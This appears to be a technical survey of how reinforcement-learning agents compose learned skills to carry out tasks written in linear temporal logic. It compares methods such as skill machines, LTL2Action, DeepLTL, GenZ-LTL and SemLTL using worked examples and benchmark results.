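Training a separate skill for every condition is impractical. Three propositions give eight possible labels, and a condition can accept any subset of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 conditions. With ten propositions, the number of conditions has more than 300 digits. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) showed how to calculate the skill for a combined condition from the skills for its parts.

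Each skill is a value function, which estimates the total reward the agent can still collect after each action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. These value functions give a separate value for every goal in the environment, including goals outside the current task, whereas an ordinary value function covers only the best way to finish the task. To learn these values, the agent practises reaching each goal and gets a large penalty if it ends at a different one.

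In the first test, a robot moves between four rooms, each with a goal at its centre. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, and stopping at a wanted goal gives 2. Suppose stopping at an unwanted goal gives −0.1, and the robot is 2 steps from the top-right goal, 8 from the top-left, 10 from the bottom-right and 16 from the bottom-left. The task "top" is to stop at the goal in either upper room, so the top-left goal has a value of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 and the bottom-left goal has a value of −0.1 − 1.6 = −1.7. The first two rows of the table show tasks the robot has learned, and the other three are calculated from those rows by arithmetic.

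| Task | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Robot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.2 | 1.8 | −1.7 | −1.1 | Top right |
| Left | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 | Top left |
| Top and left | 1.2 | −0.3 | −1.7 | −1.1 | Top left |
| Top or left | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | −1.1 | Top right |
| Not left | −0.9 | 1.8 | −1.7 | 1.0 | Top right |

"And" takes the smaller of the two values in each column, and "or" takes the larger. "Not" adds the value the goal would have if the task included it to the value it would have if the task didn't, then subtracts the current value. For the bottom-right goal, this gives 1.0 + (−1.1) − (−1.1) = 1.0. An ordinary value function for "top" would contain only the route to the top-right room, so it wouldn't help find the one room that is both top and left.

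In the four rooms, an agent that has learned two tasks can do 16 combined ones, and in general K learned tasks give 2 to the power 2ᴷ. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also trained a neural network on images from a simple video game, to collect blue objects in one task and squares in another. Without more training, the agent could collect blue squares, anything blue or square, or anything blue or square but not both.

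Each column of the table contains only two different numbers, one for tasks that include that goal and one for tasks that don't. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) prove in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that this is always true when the outcomes of actions are not random. So the agent needs just two value functions, one for a task that includes every goal and one for a task that includes none. To build a new skill, a program takes the number for each goal from the first function if the new task includes that goal, and from the second if it doesn't. In their experiments, this was faster than the original arithmetic, and learning extra tasks did not improve final performance.

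The proofs require that all tasks share one deterministic environment and differ only in the reward for each goal. If outcomes are random, taking the maximum can select a worse action. Suppose a robot has three buttons. The first leads to A with probability 0.8, the second leads to B with probability 0.8, and otherwise both lead somewhere useless. The third leads to A or B with equal probability. For the task "A or B", the third button always succeeds, but its value is only 0.5 for each goal separately. Taking the maximum therefore selects one of the other buttons, which fail one time in five.

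Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in the worst case every possible set of wanted goals needs a different best action. With 16 goals there are 65,535 such sets. They also tested combined skills in a 16-room grid where the robot's moves went astray with a probability of up to 0.5. The combined skills stayed close to the best possible return when moves rarely went astray and fell below it as this became more common.

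### Skill machines

Each four-room task ends at a single goal. *Skill Machines* extends the method to tasks with several steps by giving each state of a reward machine its own combined skill.

The agent first learns a basic skill for each proposition. It can choose to stop at any time, and its goal is then the set of propositions true where it stopped. The agent's state also records which of certain propositions have changed since the skill began, so that a task can forbid things from happening on the way. For example, let c mean "the robot is at the coffee machine" and k̂ mean "the carpet proposition has changed on the way". A robot that starts off the carpet and reaches the coffee machine without touching it stops at the goal {c}. If it crossed the carpet, it stops at {c, k̂}. These goals have different values, so the rules for "and" and "not" can produce a skill for c ∧ ¬k̂, "reach the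 coffee machine without having touched the carpet".

A planner then assigns a skill to each machine state, using only the reward machine and no information about the building. With a discount factor of 0.9, the arrow from Carrying to Done is worth 1, the arrow from Start to Carrying is worth 0.9, and the arrows to Failed are worth 0. For each state, the planner chooses a skill that reaches the condition on the most valuable arrow and avoids the conditions on arrows worth 0. Start therefore gets the skill c ∧ ¬k̂, and Carrying gets o ∧ ¬k̂. The result is a skill machine, which has the same states and arrows as the reward machine but gives the agent a skill in each state. When the state changes, the record of carpet contact is cleared for the next skill.

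*Skill Machines* proves two theorems about this construction. According to the first, every reward machine has a skill machine in which the best action is always among those with the highest value under the current skill. For each machine state, the proof uses the skill for achieving whatever the task's best policy makes true there. So a suitable skill machine exists, but the agent can't find it this way because it doesn't have the best policy.

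The second theorem guarantees that the agent completes the task with the skill machine that the planner actually builds, though perhaps by a roundabout route. The main assumption is that the agent can make the condition on any arrow true from any position. This fails in an office whose only coffee machine is surrounded by carpet, because no route to the machine avoids the carpet. The paper also assumes that the outcome of every action is certain.

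The first experiments used an office grid of 120 squares with ten propositions. The agent practised 11 basic skills for 100,000 steps in total, then attempted four tasks without further learning. The tasks ranged from delivering coffee without breaking a decoration to a long round of mail, coffee and patrols. Over 60 independent runs, the agent's returns were close to the best from the start. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with 400,000 steps of practice on the tasks themselves, struggled to learn to deliver both coffee and mail and never learned the longest task.

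In a second set of experiments, the agent used images of 84 by 84 pixels and had to collect coloured shapes in patterns such as "blue objects or squares, but never blue squares". Its average return over 100 runs was again close to the best possible, but it sometimes failed on the two hardest of the four tasks because small errors in the basic skills added up. For a third environment, with continuous movement and 60 sensor readings, the paper shows sample paths for six tasks but gives no success rates.

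Two further experiments were designed to violate the assumption about reachable conditions. In one, a coffee machine was a trap that the agent could never leave. The agent always went to the nearest coffee machine, so when that was the trap, it got stuck and never delivered the coffee.

In the other, the task was F o ∧ (¬o U c), "reach the office, but not before the coffee machine". A robot that was at both places at once would satisfy this formula immediately, so the planner gave the arrow for c ∧ o a value of 1 and the arrow for coffee alone 0.9. No square in the building had both labels, so the agent pursued an impossible condition and failed every time. As with the satisfiability check, the fix is to add the missing fact about the building, here by deleting arrows that require both labels.

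The agent can also use the skill machine as a starting point for more training. It explores by following the combined skill until what it has learned about the new task seems to work better. In both experiments this produced the best policy, but it required practice on the new task.

### Planning with stored skills

Other methods keep a collection of complete skills and search for an order in which to use them. *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a parent who must buy groceries, pick up a child and go home without driving into a lake. The parent can skip the pickup if their partner phones to say they will do it. Buying groceries, picking up the child and getting home are subgoals, and the agent learns one skill for each. The lake is something to avoid, and the phone call is an event outside the agent's control.

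For each skill and starting position, the agent also learns the total penalty for using the skill and how likely the skill is to reach its subgoal. The planner combines these estimates with the automaton and works backwards from the end of the task, so its first choice takes account of penalties at later steps. For a new task, the agent only has to redo the planner's calculation. Araki and colleagues report that this takes 10 to 50 rounds of updates and no new experience in the environment. They tested the method on four tasks in a delivery grid, with a simulated arm that moves in two dimensions, and with a simulated arm that picks up and places objects in three dimensions. They also prove that the plan is the best possible with the available skills if every skill always reaches its subgoal and certain other conditions hold.

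Every skill's training includes a penalty for driving into the lake. The planner can put the subgoals in a new order, but it can't make the skills avoid anything they weren't trained to avoid. If a new task forbids the motorway, for example, the agent has to learn new skills.

*LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) records what each skill avoids. The agent first trains on whole formulas, and a program then cuts the learned policies into reusable pieces. A policy for ¬k U c, for example, contains a piece that reaches c while k stays false. The program runs each policy many times from each position and records which arrow of the reward machine each run triggers. It stores each piece with the condition that must hold throughout, the condition that ends it and its probability of success from each position.

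Given a new formula, the program deletes every arrow for which it has no suitable piece. It then looks for the remaining paths to success and runs the piece most likely to advance along one of them. If that piece doesn't advance the machine, the program discards it and tries another. If none is left, it reports failure. The method covers only tasks that a finite run can complete.

An example from Liu and colleagues shows how LTL-Transfer differs from running skills in order. In a Minecraft-like grid with wood and an axe, the agent has learned to fetch each separately. Its new task is to fetch wood, but not before the axe. The skill for fetching the axe may cross a square with wood on the way, which would break the rule. An agent that just chained its two skills would make this mistake, whereas LTL-Transfer finds no suitable piece of either skill and doesn't start.

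After training on 50 formulas, the agent completed more than 90 percent of 500 new ones and never violated a safety constraint. Liu and colleagues also tested the method on a four-legged robot with an arm, in a mock household. In one task, the robot fetched a book, took it to a desk, then fetched a bottle of juice and took it to the same desk. The formula for this task was F(book ∧ F(desk ∧ F(juice ∧ F desk))), and the robot carried it out with four stored skills in a row. The trial shows that the method can run on a physical robot, but this formula contains no prohibitions, so the task tests only the order of the steps.

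GCRL-LTL, which Qiu, Mao and Zhu introduced in 2023, replaces the collection of skills with one policy that takes a goal as input. Given a formula, it searches the automaton for the path with the lowest total weight, where the weight of each arrow estimates how hard that step is for the policy. Suppose the task is "take coffee to the office, or collect the mail", and the weights are 10 for getting the coffee, 30 for then taking it to the office and 25 for collecting the mail. Getting the coffee is the easiest first step, but the search chooses the mail because 25 is less than 10 + 30.

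In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) criticise GCRL-LTL for training without an explicit safety constraint. Their method, GenZ-LTL, also trains one policy on single goals, but each goal includes what to avoid, which the method treats separately from the reward.

### GenZ-LTL

GenZ-LTL takes its subgoals from a Büchi automaton, much as Jackermeier and Abate's method does. Each arrow from the automaton's current state that lies on a path to success gives a label to reach, and arrows that leave all such paths give the labels to avoid. A reach-avoid subgoal combines one label to reach with all the labels to avoid. For example, if the agent can advance through either "a and b" or c, and must avoid d and e, its two possible subgoals are to reach "a and b" while avoiding d and e, or to reach c while avoiding d and e.

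During training, the agent receives one random subgoal at a time, never a whole formula, and gets another when it succeeds. The episode ends if the agent touches something it should avoid or runs out of time. This makes training simpler than in methods that train agents on whole formulas or on gradually lengthening sequences.

Many methods combine a positive reward for success and a negative one for breaking a rule into one total, so speed and safety compete. GenZ-LTL separately estimates the usual discounted reward for reaching the subgoal and the worst safety reading the agent will meet on the rest of the run. The reading is 1 at a forbidden label and −1 everywhere else. Because the safety estimate uses the worst reading instead of a sum, no number of safe steps can make up for a violation. Where the safety estimate can be kept at or below zero, training maximises the reward under that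 constraint. Elsewhere, it tries to reduce the violation. A neural network only approximates these estimates, so the constraint doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will never break a rule.

GenZ-LTL also simplifies what the agent observes. In one test environment, a robot has a separate set of distance readings for each colour of zone on the floor. For the subgoal "reach blue, avoid yellow and magenta", a program gives the policy the blue readings as "reach" and the smaller of the yellow and magenta readings in each direction as "avoid". If yellow is at distances 4, 8 and 3 in three directions and magenta is at 6, 1 and 7, the "avoid" readings are 4, 1 and 3. These inputs don't identify the colours. The policy also needs no separate description of the subgoal, which would otherwise take 20 yes-or-no inputs for four propositions and 1,034 for ten.

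This lets the agent handle colours that were absent from its training. On tasks with three reach-avoid subgoals in a row, its success rate was 96 percent with the original four colours and 93 percent with ten, and violations occurred in 2 percent of runs in both cases. However, the new propositions must come from the same kind of sensor. The method can't substitute "moving too fast" for "in the yellow zone". Guo and colleagues describe adapting to such propositions without training as an open problem.

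The agent compares the possible subgoals using its two estimates and pursues the one that offers the best balance of progress and safety. If it doesn't reach the subgoal within a time limit, the program marks that subgoal as impossible and switches to another. The limit is based on the longest time a subgoal took once training had settled. In one experiment, the task was to avoid yellow until reaching either magenta or a place that was both blue and green. The researchers put the blue and green zones near the robot but didn't let them overlap. Agents trained with other methods tended to get stuck trying to reach the nonexistent overlap, while the GenZ-LTL agent switched to magenta and reached it.

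Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with several other methods, including GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL. DeepLTL, by Jackermeier and Abate, uses a policy that reads the whole list of subgoals. One environment was a grid of 49 squares with 12 letters, each in two random places, and the other was the floor with coloured zones. One of the harder tasks was to reach blue, then green without touching yellow, then yellow, then blue again without touching magenta or green. The table gives the average percentage of successful runs, with the percentage of violations in brackets. In the remaining runs, the agent ran out of time without completing or violating the task.

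| Tasks | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, four simpler formulas | 98 (0) | 87 (0) | 87 (3) |
| Letters, four harder formulas | 95 (0) | 76 (1) | 65 (11) |
| Zones, four simpler formulas | 99 (1) | 91 (4) | 88 (5) |
| Zones, four harder formulas | 98 (1) | 87 (3) | 70 (9) |

The developers themselves ran each method 500 times per formula, spread over five separately trained agents. How the agents chose actions affects the result. Every agent always took its average action, whereas Jackermeier and Abate had let theirs sample actions from its learned distribution in the letter grid. When Guo and colleagues also allowed sampling, DeepLTL succeeded more often but broke more rules.

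The gap was much larger with a simulated four-legged robot, which has eight joints to control. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 95 percent of runs on the simpler zone formulas and 93 percent on the harder ones, compared with 9 percent and 0 percent for DeepLTL. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two methods handle falls while the robot learns to walk. The episode ended if the robot fell headfirst, and GenZ-LTL treats falling as a safety violation, while DeepLTL only subtracts a penalty from the reward.

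For tasks that never end, test runs could last up to 10,000 steps, ten times as long as in training. When the task was to keep visiting blue and green while never touching yellow or magenta, GenZ-LTL completed 55 rounds on average, compared with 30 each for DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL. It touched a forbidden color in 7 percent of runs, compared with 39 percent for DeepLTL and 37 percent for GCRL-LTL. This is a clear improvement, but the formula forbids yellow and magenta forever. If violations continued at the same rate, about half of all runs of 100,000 steps would contain one.

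### Myopia

An agent is myopic if it pursues its current subgoal without regard to later ones. For example, an agent might be given the formula F(blue ∧ F green), "reach blue, then green", on a floor with two blue zones. The nearer zone is 2 steps away but behind a one-way door, and from there it takes 10 steps to reach green. The farther zone is 4 steps away and 3 steps from green. A myopic agent would go to the nearer zone and take 12 steps in total, although going to the farther one would take only 7.

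The subgoal "reach blue" alone gives a policy no incentive to choose the farther zone. With a discount factor of 0.94, which GenZ-LTL uses in the letter grid, the nearer zone is worth 0.94² ≈ 0.88 and the farther one 0.94⁴ ≈ 0.78. Discounting over the whole task makes the farther zone the better choice, at 0.94⁷ ≈ 0.65 compared with 0.94¹² ≈ 0.48 for the nearer one.

Searching the automaton, as GCRL-LTL does, doesn't solve the problem. Both zones trigger the same arrow, so the automaton has only one path to search. A skill machine has the same difficulty, because "blue" describes both zones. If its skills are learned without discounting, moves towards either zone get equal ratings. The best action is then among the top-rated ones, as the first theorem requires, but the ratings don't distinguish it from the others. With discounting, the skill for blue gives higher ratings to moves towards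 the nearer zone.

The planner in the Logical Options Framework could find the shorter route because it adds up the costs of all the steps. However, each of the framework's subgoals must correspond to a single place, so the designer would have to give the two zones separate names and write a formula that accepts either.

In this example the myopic agent still satisfies the formula and loses only five steps. It would fail if it had a deadline of ten steps, or if the nearer zone were a trap, like the coffee machine in the skill machine experiment. A bad first choice can therefore lower the probability of satisfying the formula as well as the agent's speed, depending on whether the environment lets the agent recover.

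Guo and colleagues accept that GenZ-LTL is myopic but argue that single subgoals are easier to learn and generalise better. If there are four colours, and each subgoal names one to reach and any number of the other three to avoid, including none, there are 4 × 8 = 32 subgoals, and an agent can practise each one many times. There are up to 32⁵, or about 34 million, sequences of five such subgoals. An agent that reads sequences practises only a small fraction of them, usually up to some maximum length, and may do badly on longer ones. Looking ahead also helps only if the agent can observe what lies ahead. When the researchers hid half of the environment from the robots, GenZ-LTL still did better than DeepLTL.

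On the four simpler zone-task formulas, successful GenZ-LTL runs took 255 steps on average and DeepLTL runs took 220, so GenZ-LTL was about 16 percent slower. On the four harder formulas, where the subgoal sequences were longer than those DeepLTL had practised, GenZ-LTL took 409 steps and DeepLTL took 505. GenZ-LTL's myopia slowed it on the shorter tasks, but on the longer ones the advantage of simpler training outweighed this. The robot could always leave the zones again, so these tests provide little evidence about environments with traps or one-way doors.

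GenZ-LTL reports failure when it runs out of subgoals, but the task may have been possible with a different first choice. Guo and colleagues suggest that if an agent can restart in the same environment, it could try the possible sequences one after another. Restarting is easy in a simulator, but with a physical robot, someone may have to put everything back in place before each attempt.

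## Experiments with a single policy that reads the whole task

A policy that receives only its current subgoal has no basis for choosing the coffee machine nearest the office, even if the office is its next destination. Instead of combining skills, researchers can train one policy on many random tasks and give it each full task as input, so that it can learn how later steps should change earlier ones.

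Turning a task into numbers is difficult because a neural network usually has a fixed number of inputs, while a formula can have any length, and the right action also depends on how much of the task the agent has already done. In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) say that a good encoding should have the same format for every task, change as the agent makes progress, and be quick to compute while the agent is acting. Tasks that call for similar behaviour should also have similar encodings, or practice on one won't help with the other.

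### Networks wired like the formula

Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, built the formula into the structure of the network. Each operator and each proposition has its own small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. For a new formula, a program connects copies of these networks in the shape of the formula's syntax tree. In F c ∧ G ¬k, the network for "and" sits at the top and exchanges signals with those for "eventually" and "always", which connect to the parts below them. The state of the top network determines the action. Every "eventually" in every formula uses the same learned weights, so training on thousands of formulas pushes those weights to represent "eventually" in a way that works across formulas.

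Random formulas make poor training material because almost any behaviour satisfies most of them. Kuo and colleagues discarded formulas satisfied by more than 0.0001 percent of possible sequences, as well as those too similar to the previous formula. They tested the agent in two settings. In Symbol, it writes a sequence of 15 steps using five symbols. In Craft, it moves around a small map inspired by Minecraft, picking things up and dropping them. The table gives the percentage of formulas the agent carried out without error. A formula's length is the number of operators and propositions in it.

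| Formulas | Symbol | Craft | Craft, formula hidden from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 97 | 73 | 43 |
| New, length 1–10 | 90 | 67 | 48 |
| New, length 10–15 | 60 | 52 | 38 |
| New, length 15–20 | 39 | 57 | 31 |

The last column shows results for agents that never received the formula. In Craft, such an agent still satisfied nearly half of the new formulas, so the 67 percent achieved with the formula is less impressive than it looks. In Symbol, an agent without the formula satisfied only 15 percent, so the formula clearly made the difference there. Training on 1,000 formulas instead of 10,000 reduced success on new Symbol formulas from 90 to 65 percent.

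These networks receive no record of progress, so they must infer from memory which parts of the formula the agent has already dealt with.

### Rewriting the formula as events occur

Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, took that burden off the network. After every step, a program rewrites the formula so that it states only what remains to be done, a procedure called LTL progression. A proposition becomes "true" if the current label contains it and "false" if it doesn't. The rule for "until" is

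prog(φ U ψ) = prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

In words, either ψ is dealt with now, or φ holds now and the whole "until" carries over to the next step.

An empty label leaves the coffee formula, ¬k U (c ∧ (¬k U o)), unchanged. The label {c} turns it into (¬k U o) ∨ (¬k U (c ∧ (¬k U o))). Any run that satisfies the second half also satisfies the first, so a standard program simplifies this to ¬k U o, "no carpet until the office". From there, {o} gives "true" and {k} gives "false". Only four formulas can arise, and they correspond to the automaton's states Start, Carrying, Done and Failed. Progression therefore tracks the same information as the automaton, but in formulas whose meaning can be read directly.

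The agent receives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes "true", −1 when it becomes "false", and 0 otherwise. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that a policy that sees only the environment's state and the remaining formula can do as well as one that remembers the entire run. However, the agent cannot learn tasks that never end. For example, the formula G F o, "at the office infinitely often", progresses to itself whether or not the robot is at the office, so the agent never gets a reward.

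LTL2Action uses a graph neural network to turn the remaining formula into numbers. Each operator and proposition in the syntax tree starts with its own list of numbers. Each node repeatedly combines its list with those of the nodes below it, and the resulting list at the top represents the whole formula. The network can start learning without any environment, through an exercise in which the agent makes one proposition true at each step and tries to finish random formulas as quickly as possible. Agents that began this way learned faster in the real environments.

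The first experiment again tested for myopia. Two rooms each contain a blue square, one also has a red square and the other a green one, and each door locks behind the agent. The task is "blue, then red" or "blue, then green" with equal probability. A policy given only the goal of reaching blue had to guess the room and succeeded half the time, while LTL2Action learned to choose the correct room.

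The larger experiments used the grid of 49 squares with 12 letters. In one set of tasks, the agent must complete several sequences in parallel, such as "C, A, B in that order, and D, A in that order", which visiting D, C, A, B satisfies. This set contains more than 5 × 10³⁹ different tasks. On these tasks, a myopic agent also completed everything it was given, but more slowly than LTL2Action. Its discounted score of 0.40 corresponds to finishing in about 15 steps, and LTL2Action's 0.48 to about 12.

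The second set has more than 970 million tasks and adds letters to avoid. The table gives the average reward, where 1 means the agent always succeeded and −1 means it always failed. "Longer" tasks have sequences of up to six steps instead of three, and "wider" tasks have up to three parallel sequences instead of two.

| Agent | Like training | Longer | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action, graph network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
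| Myopic | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Recurrent network, no progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |

Progression accounts for most of the gain over the last row. But on wider tasks, the agent that read the whole formula did no better than the myopic agent unless its graph network was first trained on the preliminary exercise, which raised the agent's score to 0.64.

In *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues applied a graph network to finite automata instead of formulas. Every path through a finite automaton is a series of reach-avoid tasks, so they first trained the network on automata built from these series. The resulting encodings are called RAD embeddings, for "reach-avoid derived". A follow-up, *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes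 how to learn encodings that provably retain the information a policy needs to perform every task optimally. Finite automata can express some counting tasks that LTL can't, such as "reach blue after an even number of visits to green", but not tasks that never end.

### How DeepLTL works

DeepLTL, by Jackermeier and Abate, uses a program to list the paths through the automaton and gives the policy one path at a time, rather than an encoding of the whole automaton.

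Each of these ways is a path to an accepting state that the run can keep revisiting. Each arrow on the path gives a set of labels to reach and a set to avoid, which contains every label that would take the automaton off the path. The table shows the path for the coffee task.

| Step | Labels to reach | Labels to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Carrying | {c} | {k} |
| Carrying to Done | {o} | {k} |
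| Done to Done | any | none |

The label {o} isn't in the first row because visiting the office without coffee leaves the automaton in Start. If a task never ends, the program cuts off the sequence after a fixed number of rounds.

A network then encodes the sequence. It represents each set of labels as the sum of the labels' learned vectors, so their order makes no difference. A recurrent network processes the steps in reverse, ending with the current step, which therefore has the most influence on the result. The policy receives this result together with its observations.

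Training uses random sequences rather than formulas, with a new sequence generated at the start of each episode. The agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing the sequence. Touching a label it should avoid gives −1 and ends the episode immediately. Because the reward for success comes only at the end, the agent has a reason to pick the coffee machine that makes the trip to the office short. The sequences get harder as the agent improves. In the letter grid, it starts with one letter to reach and one to avoid, moves on when it succeeds 95 percent of the time, and ends with sequences of three steps, each with up to two letters to reach and three to avoid. Without this curriculum, agents learned more slowly and differed more from one another.

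Along with the policy, the agent learns a value function that estimates the discounted reward for any sequence from any position. In the coffee example from the first section, the robot is one move from the coffee machine and needs four moves to finish the task. With the letter grid's discount factor of 0.94, a perfect estimate would be 0.94⁴, or about 0.78. Once the robot has the coffee, the automaton is in Carrying, the program supplies the shorter sequence "reach o, avoid k", and the perfect estimate rises to 0.94³, or about 0.83.

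The coffee formula allows only one path. When there are several, the agent follows the one with the highest value, so its plan takes safety into account. Suppose a robot must reach green or yellow and never touch blue. Green is 10 steps away, but blue lies in between and the robot touches it 40 percent of the time. Yellow is 20 steps away with nothing in between. If failures take as long as successes, green is worth (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.94¹⁰, or about 0.11, and yellow is worth 0.94²⁰, or about 0.29, so the robot goes to yellow.

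Jackermeier and Abate built a situation like this in the zones environment. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6 percent of runs, LTL2Action in 50.2 percent and GCRL-LTL, which plans its route without checking for blue, in 9.2 percent.

DeepLTL forbids a label only if it would lower the estimated value by at least 0.4. Forbidding every label that takes the automaton off its current path would rule out some ways of completing the task. For example, if the task is "bring coffee to the office or collect the mail", an agent on the coffee path would be forbidden to collect the mail, even though that completes the task.

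### What DeepLTL achieved

The main comparison covered three environments: the letter grid, the floor with coloured zones, and a flat world in which coloured regions overlap, so that several propositions can be true at once. Each method trained for 15 million steps in each environment. Jackermeier and Abate trained five agents per method from different random starts and ran each agent 500 times per formula. The table averages their results over the formulas in each environment, and its step counts include only successful runs.

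| Formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (5) | 62%, 30 steps | 94%, 17 steps | 99%, 10 steps |
| Zones (6) | 62%, 334 steps | 87%, 347 steps | 93%, 227 steps |
| Overlapping regions (5) | 59% | 58% | 97% |

One would expect planning ahead to produce the gap in steps between DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL. In the overlapping regions, though, another method took fewer steps than DeepLTL on three of the five formulas. On one of these, GCRL-LTL needed 18 steps and DeepLTL 37, but GCRL-LTL succeeded in only 64 percent of runs, against 100 percent for DeepLTL, and a method that finishes only from easy starting positions will have a low step count.

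Some of the formulas are also easier than they look. One requires the robot to go to magenta before reaching yellow if it visits green or blue on the way. A robot that goes straight to yellow satisfies the formula without ever triggering that condition. DeepLTL succeeded in 98 percent of runs on this formula, in 106 steps on average, its best figures for any of the six zone formulas. These figures are weak evidence that the agent can react when the condition does arise.

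On tasks that never end, DeepLTL could be compared only with GCRL-LTL. It completed more rounds per run on all six formulas, ranging from 1.7 against 1.3 on the hardest zone task to 17.8 against 6.7 on a letter-grid task. When the task was to reach blue and stay there, DeepLTL stayed for an average of 563 steps after committing to stay, and GCRL-LTL stayed for 266. GCRL-LTL has no action for committing, so Jackermeier and Abate counted from its first entry into blue, which may have lowered its average.

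In the letter grid, training on short sequences was enough for DeepLTL to handle longer ones. On random tasks with six reach-avoid steps, twice the training maximum, it succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for GCRL-LTL and 13 percent for LTL2Action.

In the zones, DeepLTL and RAD embeddings had about equal success rates on small automata, though DeepLTL usually finished in about two thirds as many steps. On two tasks whose automata had 15 and 19 states, DeepLTL succeeded in 92 and 94 percent of runs, and RAD embeddings in 65 and 66 percent. Results varied widely among the five RAD agents on those two tasks, so a different five might have narrowed the gap. DeepLTL's program needs only an automaton, which doesn't have to come from an LTL formula, so DeepLTL also managed the even-number task that LTL can't express.

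A formula's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. DeepLTL reached 98 percent on a formula with 11 letters and an automaton of 656 states, but only 82 percent on "avoid a, b, c, d and e until f, then reach g". The second task forbids ten of the 49 squares, which leaves the agent little room to move.

### Building only the states a run needs

DeepLTL has to build the whole automaton and list every path to an accepting loop before it can act. The number of paths can grow much faster than the number of states. If the agent can be in only one place at a time, the task "visit eight places in any order" needs 256 states but has 8! = 40,320 paths, one for each order.

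Abate and colleagues avoid the list with SemLTL, which uses newer translation programs that label each automaton state with formulas instead of only a number. The main label is the formula that remains after progression, as in LTL2Action. A second label handles recurring goals. For G F o, the main formula never changes, so the second label tracks F o. When the robot reaches the office, F o becomes true. The program then records a visit to an accepting state and resets the label to F o. The recorded visit supplies the reward that LTL2Action lacked. Since the labels of the next state follow from those of the current one, the program can build each state when the run reaches it.

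The policy receives numbers calculated from the labels instead of the labels themselves, starting with a measure called trueness. For F c ∧ G ¬k, "fetch coffee and never touch the carpet", the program treats F c and G ¬k as two independent yes-or-no facts. Only one of their four combinations makes the formula true, so its trueness is 0.25. After {c} only G ¬k remains, with a trueness of 0.5. After {k} the formula is false, with a trueness of 0. The policy therefore receives the change in trueness for each label, +0.25 for coffee, −0.25 for carpet and 0 for the office, which is a fair summary of what to do next. The measure is sometimes crude, since F c ∧ G ¬c also has a trueness of 0.25 although nothing can satisfy it.

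Trueness covers only the next event, so a policy that used only trueness would be myopic. Another set of numbers estimates, for each pair of propositions, how much the second will matter once the first has come true. Abate and colleagues tested these numbers in a variant of the locked-room problem that has one-way conveyor belts instead of doors. The agent succeeded half the time without them and learned the best policy with them.

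They then compared the methods on families of random formulas, with eight zone colours instead of four. The table gives success rates in percent. "None" means the program had produced no action after ten minutes.

| Formulas | Average automaton states | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, from earlier tests | 9 | 67 | 98 | 98 |
| Letters, one letter always forbidden | 1,072 | 12 | none | 91 |
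| Zones, from earlier tests | 9 | 52 | 93 | 92 |
| Zones, changing prohibitions | 83 | 66 | 98 | 93 |
| Zones, one colour always forbidden | 1,162 | 39 | none | 79 |

On these tasks, all of which have an end, DeepLTL does at least as well as SemLTL when it can finish its search. SemLTL also works on the tasks where DeepLTL can't finish, and it built only about seven of the thousand or more states in each run. Whether DeepLTL can finish doesn't depend only on the number of states. It handled 656 states in its own tests but timed out here on a family of endless tasks that averaged 38 states. On the five families of endless tasks where DeepLTL did finish, SemLTL reached accepting states more often, though the difference was larger than the spread in the results on only one of them.

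Another family consists of eight rules of the form "if you touch this letter, you must later reach one of those", all in force until the agent reaches a goal. SemLTL succeeded every time in the letter grid, but it built only 2.8 of about 300 states per run, which suggests that the agent mostly walked to the goal without triggering any rule. The endless version of this family prevents this by requiring the agent to touch one of the triggers infinitely often. In that version, SemLTL built about seven states per run and completed three to four rounds.

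### When several propositions are true at once

DeepLTL describes each step by listing labels, which works well if only one proposition can be true at a time. If ten propositions can vary freely, there are 1,024 labels, and the step "at the coffee machine" has to list 512 of them. DeepLTL learns separate numbers for each label, so the policy gets no help from the fact that all 512 contain the same proposition.

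StructLTL, by Jackermeier and colleagues, replaces the lists with short logical conditions. For example, if the propositions are a, b, c and d, and the labels that advance the automaton are {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}, the condition is a ∧ ¬c. A standard algorithm for simplifying electronic circuits finds the shortest condition. The network learns a set of numbers for each proposition and adjusts them if the proposition is negated. It combines these numbers first within each "and", then across each "or". What the agent has learned about a and about b can then help it with a ∧ b. To plan ahead, the network adjusts its encoding of the current step using the later steps, giving less weight to those further off.

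In a 2025 workshop paper with the same title, Jackermeier and colleagues picked the conditions from a set of templates, encoded them with a graph network and tested the method in an environment based on chess. The full paper drops all three. In its experiments, a graph network learned quickly at first but became unstable as training went on.

The full paper reports results for ten agents per method, each run 512 times per formula. In one environment, a variant of the zones, all the green zones disappear as soon as the robot enters a purple one. A robot that has to visit both must therefore go to green first, whatever order the formula lists them in. On three formulas in which entering purple too early could ruin the task, StructLTL succeeded in 92 to 94 percent of runs, DeepLTL in 78 to 89 percent and the myopic GenZ-LTL in 49 to 65 percent. On the other five zone formulas, GenZ-LTL was about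 as successful as StructLTL, and it took fewer steps on all eight.

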